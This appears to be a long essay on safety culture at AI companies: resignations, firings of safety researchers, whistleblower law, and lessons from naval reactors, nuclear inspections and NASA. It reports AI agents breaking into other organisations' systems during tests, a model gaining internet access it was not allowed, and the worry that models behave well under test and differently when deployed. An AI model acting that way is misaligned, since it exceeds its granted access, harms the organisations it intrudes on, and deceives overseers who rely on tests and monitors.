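Eight units are a small sample, and both studies looked at everyday work in small teams. Edmondson didn't test whether people would contradict a founder or whether speaking up prevented disasters. A tester who feels safe with her own manager could still be unwilling to raise a concern in front of Altman.

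Joshua Achiam, who then led OpenAI's mission alignment team, criticised the company publicly in 2025. A small nonprofit had accused it of using legal demands to intimidate supporters of SB 53, a proposed California law on AI safety. According to Mint's *OpenAI accused of using intimidation tactics*, Achiam prefaced his criticism with "At what is possibly a risk to my whole career". He did speak up, but his wording suggests he didn't feel completely safe doing so. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, rejected the accusation. OpenAI later closed Achiam's team, though there is no public evidence that it did so because of his criticism.

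### What the resignations of Leike and Coxon changed

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a back seat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). His evidence was firsthand, because his own team had struggled to get computing power. By the end of the month he had joined Anthropic to do nearly the same job. OpenAI had lost a senior researcher to a competitor, a loss that even a founder who disagreed with Leike would notice.

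OpenAI closed the team instead of replacing its leaders. Less than two weeks after Leike's statement, its board created the Safety and Security Committee, with Altman as a member until that September. The resignations may have made the board act sooner, but it could already have been planning the committee.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 got far more attention. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model. He wrote in a post that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that could improve itself. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the post had more than 115 million views within about a day. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before he would have received any of its shares. He still had shares in OpenAI, but his warning was unlikely to raise their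 value.

Coxon told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he worried that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". This was a prediction, whereas Leike had described something that had already happened. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reported that Coxon rejects the label "whistleblower", since he revealed no secrets and only said in public what researchers say in private.

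His colleagues' reactions support this. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was right (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem. He could say this and keep working there, which is a good sign about Anthropic's culture. But Amodei also talks openly about catastrophe, so Hubinger wasn't contradicting his boss much. Publicly opposing a launch that the founders wanted would have been a harder test of that culture.

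Coxon's post also encouraged people inside the companies to speak up. In *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution*, Isaac and Conger quoted an Anthropic employee who wrote in a group chat, "Jacob took the group chat public." Some AI workers began urging top executives to pause development until proper safeguards were in place. That week Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals.

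Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* four days after Coxon resigned, but he gave other reasons for changing his mind and may have started writing before Coxon left. Congress felt the pressure too, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), but the two main bills the article described dated from July, and the House was about to recess until after the midterm elections. Coxon probably made executives and politicians respond sooner, but there is less evidence that he changed what they decided.

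Some critics saw Coxon's resignation as part of a coordinated campaign for regulation that would favour the biggest companies. He said he made the decision alone and then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. Those people helped spread his message. This coordination helps explain why so many people saw his post, but it has no bearing on whether he was right.

Founders can't easily predict which resignation will matter. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 and later wrote that humanity might not survive the race, a similar warning that drew much less attention. He joined METR, and if Anthropic gives METR the access Amodei has promised, Benton might eventually do more to restrain his old employer from outside than Coxon can after leaving the industry.

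### Letters from current and former staff

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" in June 2024. They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that whistleblower laws didn't protect people who reported dangers that weren't yet illegal. They asked companies to let staff criticise them over risks, create anonymous channels to boards and regulators, and promise not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed.

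The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI all stayed anonymous, so they evidently weren't sure the company would tolerate the letter. OpenAI had already set up its whistleblower hotline. The letter's larger effect was probably on lawmakers, who later wrote some of its requests into bills.

By contrast, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, a collective letter from July 2026, as companies. Their employees could therefore sign it with little risk to their jobs. The endorsements also made the letter less useful as a measure of dissent, because an employee might have signed to restrain the founders or simply because they agreed with them.

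Neither company has attributed a particular delay to the letter. Two of Isaac and Conger's sources said the companies feared they would break antitrust law if they agreed among themselves to slow down. Employees can't remove that obstacle by signing a letter, even if every founder agrees with them.

In April 2025, ten former OpenAI employees asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI from moving control of its technology from the nonprofit to a for-profit business, according to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI workers ask AGs to block for-profit conversion of ChatGPT maker*. The attorneys general had legal power over the restructuring, and Altman couldn't fire or outvote them. In May, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, and its October agreement with California made that binding. The former employees can't take all the credit, because labour leaders had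 also sent a petition and Musk was suing.

### Silence and dismissal at OpenAI

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned that spring, refused to sign. He risked shares worth nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

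The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known that the company could take back earned shares. Piper then published company documents that gave it this power and carried his signature. He may have signed them without reading them closely, which would not be very reassuring in a chief executive who also makes the final decision on safety reports. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI released most former employees from the promise and said it had never taken anyone's earned shares.

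OpenAI's decision to drop its non-disparagement rule for departing employees is the clearest case of employees changing a founder's company. It took someone willing to lose a fortune, a reporter with documents, and a rule that OpenAI could drop without delaying a product. Kokotajlo and others could then describe what they had seen.

Dismissals are harder to judge from outside because the company usually has a reason it can't or won't fully explain. In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had both worked on Superalignment, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Sutskever, who had tried to remove Altman five months earlier. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's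 safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies.

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three more researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, the company said they had handled sensitive information outside approved procedures.

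Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* summarises the Journal's later reporting that the investigation began after a September article about the design of Astra, an OpenAI model. The design reportedly improved performance but made the model's reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI suspected the three of giving details of its models to an outside safety researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. Its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their messages on Signal, an encrypted app. Some had reportedly used disappearing messages.

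The researchers deny breaking any rules. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. In a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said he was told he was being fired for how he communicated with METR, but was given no details and nothing in writing. He said that "talking to METR was my job" and believed he was actually fired for warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. In their open letter, the three said Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

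OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that the investigation had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers' letter described, according to a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote, "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns." Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, thought the reasons for the firings looked like a pretext, because OpenAI gave each researcher a different one in simultaneous meetings. That is suspicious, but three people involved in one leak could have broken different rules.

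Some evidence supports OpenAI's account. All three employees had posted about AI safety for weeks before their dismissal. On 11 September Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. A company that wanted to punish open criticism could have acted then. OpenAI is also entitled to keep the design of a powerful model secret, and secrecy may help safety if it keeps the design from a less careful developer.

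But the effect on other employees depends on what they think happened. According to Wang, the message to those still at OpenAI was that they "could be next, without being told why". If a safety researcher can't tell which conversations with METR are allowed, the safest choice for her career is to have fewer of them. OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, who will find out less if employees are afraid to talk to them.

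OpenAI could reduce that fear without publishing its secrets. The Safety and Security Committee, one of the bodies the three wrote to, could examine the evidence, interview both sides and say publicly whether the evidence supports the dismissals. The company could also write down what staff may tell an assessor.

### Whistleblower law

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects AI employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A company can't punish them for telling the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a responsible person inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

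Sayidali and colleagues point out that employees can almost never prove a firing was retaliation. SB 53 makes this somewhat easier. If a covered employee shows that her report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway.

The law probably wouldn't have covered Coxon, who built models and took his warning to the public. Wang, Korbak and Balesni had safety jobs, so it may protect warnings they gave their managers. But it doesn't protect sharing company information with an independent researcher, and a court would have to decide whether the warnings or the sharing led to their dismissal.

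The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill from Senator Chuck Grassley, would cover more people. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would protect current and former employees and contractors who report breaches of federal law or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety. This would help with the problem raised in the Right to Warn letter, that a danger can be serious without being illegal. Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in September 2026, a shortcut that a single senator can block. It was still pending in November, and if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, someone will have to reintroduce it.

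Another federal bill could weaken California's law. Representative Lori Trahan's office said that a federal package would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Trahan has since been rewriting the part on frontier models so that it would override only weaker state laws. Whether SB 53's protections for employees survive depends on the final wording.

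Anthropic privately circulated a draft bill that Wiblin said would override most of the states' main AI laws. He urged Anthropic's employees to object. After public criticism, Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better, and the company said it would rewrite the part overriding state laws. Wiblin thought the promised changes were too small because states still couldn't halt a dangerous model.

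### Why employees may not restrain a founder

Shares give employees a reason to want what the founder wants. NPR's figure for the total stake of Anthropic's employees works out to an average of about $44 million each, though early employees probably have much more than recent recruits. If a delay cut the share price by 5%, an employee with the average stake would lose about $2.2 million on paper. Few people would consciously risk a catastrophe to avoid that loss, but a tester who isn't sure whether a strange result matters has a financial reason to hope it doesn't.

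A stock-market listing also makes it easier for employees to resign on principle, so it might lead more of them to resign and make those who stay less willing to object.

Resignations also remove the people most likely to object next time, as happened on the railways Hirschman studied. Suppose 12 people on a safety team of 30 would oppose a rushed launch. If six of them and two of the others resign, the share of objectors falls from 40% to 27%. OpenAI lost a larger share of its safety-focused staff, about half of whom had left within months by August 2024, according to Fortune. The Decoder listed seven departures in the six months after the attempt to remove Altman, including Sutskever, Leike and Kokotajlo. Staying doesn't guarantee influence either. David Robinson, who left OpenAI in autumn 2026, wrote that he and his colleagues were too busy "sprinting" to consider big changes, according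 to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

Employees who leave and speak publicly aren't a fair sample, but those who stay are biased too, because they have jobs and shares to protect. Hubinger's post is useful because he agreed with Coxon's warning while he still had both. A regular anonymous survey, run and published by an outsider, would be better evidence than any resignation.

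Nearly all of these cases come from OpenAI and Anthropic. There is little public evidence that researchers have restrained Zuckerberg or Musk over AI safety, although those two founders are the hardest for shareholders to remove. Their researchers may have won arguments in private, or the researchers who cared most about safety may have chosen to work elsewhere.

Employees who are hard to replace can also use that leverage to protect a founder, as OpenAI's staff did when they threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman. Fear of rivals can strengthen this loyalty. Coxon told Mills that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. If Anthropic's trustees held back a model while employees believed a less careful company was about to overtake Anthropic, the employees might vote with the founders to abolish the trust.

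## How a safety culture is changed after failures

An accident gives executives a reason to spend money on safety and employees a reason to question habits they had stopped noticing. The effect often fades once the investigators leave. The US Navy developed careful habits for running its reactors without waiting for an accident, while the American nuclear power industry developed them after one. NASA lost a second space shuttle for much the same reasons as the first.

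### Rickover's naval reactors

Hyman Rickover, a naval officer and engineer, set up the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme in the late 1940s and led it until the government made him retire in 1982. The Navy says none of its reactors has had an accident in more than 70 years at sea.

Rickover interviewed every officer who applied to join his nuclear program, often rudely. He posted his own representatives at shipyards and laboratories, and they reported to him instead of to the site manager. Captains of nuclear ships wrote to him directly about problems. He also read copies of the letters his staff drafted each day, so he saw bad news before anyone had softened it. Dario Amodei worries about making a huge decision from a half-page memo. Rickover would have read the tester's own notes as well.

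His norms probably outlived him partly because he had chosen the programme's officers for three decades, and they ran it after he left. The protection the government gave his office when he retired probably helped too. President Reagan signed an order that kept responsibility for the reactors in one office and gave its director an eight-year term, and Congress later made this law. The equivalent at an AI company would be a head of safety whom the next chief executive couldn't replace for eight years.

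The US Navy was also in a race, against a Soviet navy that was trying to catch up. The Soviets had several serious reactor accidents, including one in 1961 that killed crew members of the submarine K-19. Rickover didn't lower his standards to match the Soviets', though he was ahead for much of the period and the government paid for delays.

AI founders have investors and paying customers, and their products change much faster than reactors do. Even the Navy has to work to maintain its safety habits. In 2014, it expelled at least 34 sailors for cheating on exams at a training site for reactor operators.

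### Peer inspections after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. Its first president, Eugene Wilkinson, had trained under Rickover and been the first captain of Nautilus, the Navy's first nuclear submarine, and he brought some of Rickover's norms to the industry.

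The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes people who run similar plants for other companies, and it spends roughly two weeks watching the staff work. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). It doesn't publish the rating, but it shares it with the chief executives of all the member companies at a private meeting, where the head of a badly run plant has to face their peers. The industry's insurer has also considered the ratings when setting premiums.

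Joseph Rees, who studied INPO for his book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), thought the system worked because an accident at the worst plant would turn the public against every plant. Each executive therefore had a selfish reason to want the others to be careful.

Peer pressure wasn't always enough. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect. The plant's managers were able to ignore their peers until 1987, when the federal regulator shut the plant down after learning that operators slept on duty. INPO's president then sent the company a scathing letter, and its top executives left.

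Safety at American reactors improved. A typical reactor shut down automatically about seven times in 1980, and less than once a year by the late 1990s. Better equipment and stricter regulation must explain part of this. The inspectors also missed serious damage. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure.

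AI companies also depend on each other's safety, since a disaster at one could bring strict laws for all of them. But most American electricity companies in 1979 had local monopolies, so they lost nothing by teaching each other. OpenAI would be reluctant to let engineers from Anthropic, a competitor, watch its training runs for two weeks, and antitrust law could get in the way even if both companies agreed. Outside evaluators are a more realistic substitute, as long as a regulator backs them.

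### What NASA didn't learn from Challenger

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven people on board. A piece of insulating foam had hit its left wing during launch. Foam had come loose on many earlier flights without causing a disaster, and managers had begun to treat it as a maintenance problem. This was another case of the normalisation of deviance that preceded the loss of Challenger in 1986.

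The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia reported in August 2003 that NASA's culture had contributed as much as the foam that struck the wing. It devoted a chapter to the similarities with the Challenger accident. Engineers had again worried about damage, and managers under schedule pressure had again been hard to convince. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers made three requests for pictures of the wing, but managers never obtained any.

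The board found that engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove it was safe. The engineers needed pictures for their proof, but couldn't get any without first proving that they needed them. An AI tester is in the same position if she needs more time to show that a strange result matters, but can't get the time until she has shown that it does.

After the Challenger accident, NASA redesigned the rocket joints and set up a safety office at its headquarters. But the new office did little to change who could stop a flight. The safety staff still depended on the shuttle programme for much of their funding, which made it awkward for them to oppose the programme's managers.

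The investigators thought Rickover's old naval programme had paid more attention to the Challenger accident than NASA had. The board noted that the programme had taught the lessons of the accident to more than 5,000 of its people since 1996, although the programme had nothing to do with the shuttle.

### Changing what supervisors talk about

In all these histories, many things changed at once, which weakens them as evidence. Two Israeli researchers, Dov Zohar and Gil Luria, ran field experiments at three companies and published the results in the *Journal of Safety Research* in 2003. They tried to change workers' behavior without training or rewarding the workers.

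The researchers asked workers about recent conversations with their supervisors and counted how many dealt with safety. If a crew described ten conversations and one was about safety, the supervisor's score was 10%. Supervisors regularly received their own scores. Their managers received them too, and could make it clear that they wanted the scores to rise. Observers separately recorded how safely the workers behaved.

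Supervisors began to talk about safety more often. Workers then behaved more safely, and their answers to questions about safety climate improved. In an earlier experiment with control groups, published in 2002, Zohar gave similar feedback to some supervisors at a maintenance centre. Their crews then had fewer minor injuries and wore earplugs more often. The supervisors who got no feedback did not change how they talked to their crews.

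These experiments produced some of the best results in the field, because the researchers changed one thing and measured what followed. The results also fit Edgar Schein's view that people learn from what their leaders pay attention to. But an observer can't tell by looking whether a tester has searched hard enough for a hidden flaw, as they can tell whether a worker is wearing earplugs. So the experiments are better evidence that supervisors matter than of how large an effect an AI company should expect.

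A founder could still copy the method with little effort. Someone outside the chain of command could ask each tester what her manager last talked to her about, then send the manager and the founder the share of conversations that dealt with danger. If the answer is nearly always the launch date, the founder has learned something he might have missed in a staff survey.

### OpenAI's response to the July incidents

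In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests.

In August, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it intended to release next and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The company said the new security standards had caused "significant costs and delays" to its research. It estimated that its expanded monitoring increased the computing power needed to run the monitored models by 20%.

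One rule in that package would have helped the engineers at NASA. If monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, and staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that it's a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. An employee who isn't sure therefore has a reason to stop, and doesn't have to prove the danger first. The rule will last only if managers don't complain about pauses that turn out to be unnecessary.

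A second failure followed within weeks, in September, when an OpenAI research model briefly got limited internet access that it wasn't supposed to have. The company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that it resumed on 1 October, with no internet access during training. Later that month, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, said they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. The first repairs hadn't been enough, but OpenAI had let outsiders look for weaknesses.

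On 28 September, OpenAI also stopped the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Employees could see that researchers' warnings had stopped a launch. Three days later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over their handling of sensitive information. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they made it harder for staff to be confident that warnings were welcome.

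### Safety cases

On 29 September OpenAI published guidelines for training the most advanced models. They call for a safety case before large runs of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to older safety-critical industries. A safety case puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead, as the Columbia investigators thought it should be.

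Under OpenAI's proposed safety guidelines for frontier AI training, several senior managers should review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the training run. The reviewers would include the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, performance reviews should also hold the managers responsible for the training accountable for the safety case and any incident. This would tie those managers' pay and promotion to following the guidelines.

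Separate vetoes help most when the reviewers think independently. If each of three reviewers has a 50% chance of noticing a serious flaw and they work independently, the chance that at least one notices it is 87.5%. That chance could be close to 50% if all three read the same summary and trust the same team. Two of the three reviewers are also in charge of improving the models, so they have a reason to hope the argument is sound.

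OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star", as quoted in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. It admitted that they are difficult to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour nobody has seen before. By 18 November it was describing them as a process it had introduced. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that such requirements "slow the pace of model releases". OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review its decisions, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees them. It would be more informative to know whether either body ever rejects a safety case than to know how many the company writes.

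The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI denied this and said that the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The disagreement may be about what counts as a team after a reorganisation. But NASA still had a safety organisation when it lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003, and that organisation's money and authority mattered more than its existence.

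### Anthropic's response

Anthropic had started some of its repairs before July. In April it paused all changes to the training environments for its released models. During the pause, which lasted about a month, staff checked the environments and found problems in more than 10% of them. Anthropic also moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet set conditions before returning to its old job. These details come from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and nobody outside the company has confirmed all of them. If they are accurate, Anthropic gave up more in the spring than many companies do after a public scandal, even though no such scandal had forced it to act.

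The failures happened in evaluations, which Anthropic admitted the effort had overlooked, especially those that other organisations ran for it. It also admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence. After the incidents, it paused external cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier training. It said it planned an independent review with METR.

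According to the same post, automated monitors had flagged some training environments as faulty, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use too long. Reviewers who see hundreds of false alarms learn to expect the next warning to be false too, much as NASA's managers learned to expect foam. Anthropic said it was tightening the rules for dismissing a warning. It could also check a random sample of dismissals every month and tell reviewers' managers how many were wrong.

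Anthropic didn't catch the July incidents as they happened. According to a follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, the earliest incident took place in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began to review its records two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure, so the company with the best reputation for caution found its failures partly because a rival had been open about a similar one. Anthropic later acknowledged that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present", an admission that is useful to other companies.

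The six-week training delay that Anthropic announced in November is stronger evidence of change than the pauses in August. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. That figure is hard to interpret because AI tools now find many flaws everywhere, and a company that looked less carefully would have reported fewer.

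### The outside evaluators

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations that will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will look for signs that models secretly work against their developers, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest training run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests.

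The terms give the evaluators some independence. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unflattering. But Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi was glad of the agreements but thought they fell short of Sam Altman's promise in September to give evaluators the same access as employees.

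People often learn about a culture through conversations. An INPO inspector reads a procedure and also hears how operators talk about it. An inspector who could report only what documents confirmed might have missed the sleeping operators at Peach Bottom. However, INPO keeps its ratings secret, and Apollo's reports will be public.

OpenAI signed the agreements on the day California sued it over the Hugging Face break-in. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blamed an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability" and said the break-in was one of 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI company had found. No court has tested Bonta's claim, but the case could force OpenAI to hand over internal messages,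 which would be better evidence of its culture than any statement by either side.

### Robinson's case against iterative deployment

In three and a half years at OpenAI, David Robinson helped write its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. He resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic in October 2026. According to People Matters, he wrote that people needed to talk about culture as well as rules and laws.

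He criticised iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing systems in steps and strengthening safeguards as problems appear. He argued that it "guarantees periodic failures" and that the time for trial and error was over, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. He wanted AI companies to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, where several layers of protection keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports his warning that a model may recognise a test, behave well, and then act differently once people are using it.

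Robinson also wanted the companies to make much more use of people who had worked on safety in aviation or nuclear power. He wrote that the moment called for a humility "that isn't natural for people who have succeeded through their extreme confidence", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. His explanation is plausible, since overconfidence is one of the better-supported findings about founders.

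The strength of his argument depends on whether the company can recover from a failure. Suppose, for illustration, that each launch has a 10% chance of going badly wrong. Over 12 launches, the chance of at least one failure is about 72%. A company could accept that risk if each failure meant a week of repairs and some embarrassment, but not if one of them might be permanent, because people have to survive a mistake to learn from it.

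According to The Indian Express, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. OpenAI has made such pauses, but the two largest followed failures, which is the pattern Robinson was complaining about, so they only partly address his complaint. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra addresses it better because the release was stopped before the public had used the model.

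### What releases can teach

OpenAI has a better case for iterative deployment than its spokesperson gave. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by thezvi, quotes a 2025 statement in which the company said it no longer expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a single jump. If AI improves gradually, each system is a chance to learn how to make the next one safe, and society has time to adapt. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Altman and his chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have compared this to cars, which became safer through seat belts, traffic laws and better roads while people kept driving.

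OpenAI describes another good example in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). It gave a small number of staff access to a new model that could work on long tasks, and the model failed in ways that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI withdrew access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. Careful planning alone would probably not have found those problems, because nobody knew to look for them.

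That example supports small, reversible steps inside a company, with someone ready to stop, more than it supports a public launch. Aircraft makers also learn from flying, but they start with test pilots and no passengers. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. This is closer to what Robinson wanted than the phrase "trial and error" suggests.

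In 2025, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objected that the company's statement leaned towards releasing a model unless there was overwhelming evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). NASA put the same burden of proof on its engineers. Iterative deployment can coexist with a safety case, but only if the person who wants to take the next step has to argue that it is safe.

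Robinson's proposal to hire from other industries has limits. A reactor engineer knows how a reactor fails, and nobody has that kind of knowledge about a model that doesn't exist yet. Nuclear power and aviation also learned much of what they know from fatal accidents. But experienced people would recognise a dismissed alarm, a safety office without a budget or a manager who wants proof of danger, because these look much the same in any industry. The nuclear companies got this experience from the Navy when they hired Wilkinson.

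### How outsiders could tell change from display

Almost everything known about the reforms of 2026 comes from the companies that made them. A company that mainly wanted the criticism to stop would also announce pauses and new committees, but a few other signs of change would be harder to fake.

The most obvious step is an anonymous survey of safety climate, run by an outsider. The outsider should ask employees whether they expect to get into trouble for delaying a launch, and report the results by team. If testers are much more pessimistic than executives, the company has a problem that an average would hide.

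American aviation has had a confidential system for reporting near misses since 1976. NASA, not the aviation regulator, runs it, and pilots who report their own mistakes get some protection from punishment. Amy Edmondson's hospital study suggests that a high number of reports can be a good sign, so asking who found each problem and who disclosed it is more useful than counting reports.

Anthropic disclosed in August that its filters against biological weapons had not run on conversations with its contractors for about 11 months, affecting 133 million chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The lapse was serious, but the company disclosed it in its own report. By contrast, KTVU reported that Google's Gemini model broke into three companies' systems during a test in May, and that Google disclosed this in September only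 after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. Google may have been preparing a disclosure anyway. OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, though it did so during a review it had to conduct because of the Hugging Face break-in.

Holding back a release that would benefit the company is better evidence of a changed safety culture than a report is. Delaying a model that isn't ready to sell shows little, because the company loses nothing by it. Timing also matters, because organizations are careful just after an accident, as NASA was after Challenger. A delay in 2028, with no recent scandal and a rival in the lead, would be much stronger evidence about OpenAI than the pauses of 2026 were.

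The Future of Life Institute combines some of this evidence in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, its staff gathered information on 35 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing, from public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire. A panel of outside experts then graded eight companies. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI and Meta got grades in the D range. No company got better than a D for its plans to prevent human extinction or loss of control.

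That edition came out before the July incidents, so its grades can't show whether the companies have improved since. The institute's campaigning is a reason to read the evidence along with the grades. A bigger limitation is that the experts mostly assess what companies have written down. A founder could raise his company's grade by publishing a good whistleblower policy that employees are too frightened to use.

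The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to measuring culture itself. One of its measures calls for companies to promote a "healthy risk culture". Suggested signs include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, reporting channels that people use, and enough independence for risk assessors to discourage excessive risk-taking. This list resembles the one nuclear experts drew up after Chernobyl, with the advantage that a regulator can ask companies whether they show these signs.

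The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains this measure, and Meta refused to sign. In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework that gives its own account of how its practices match the code (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI could also publish a staff survey, though the code doesn't require it.
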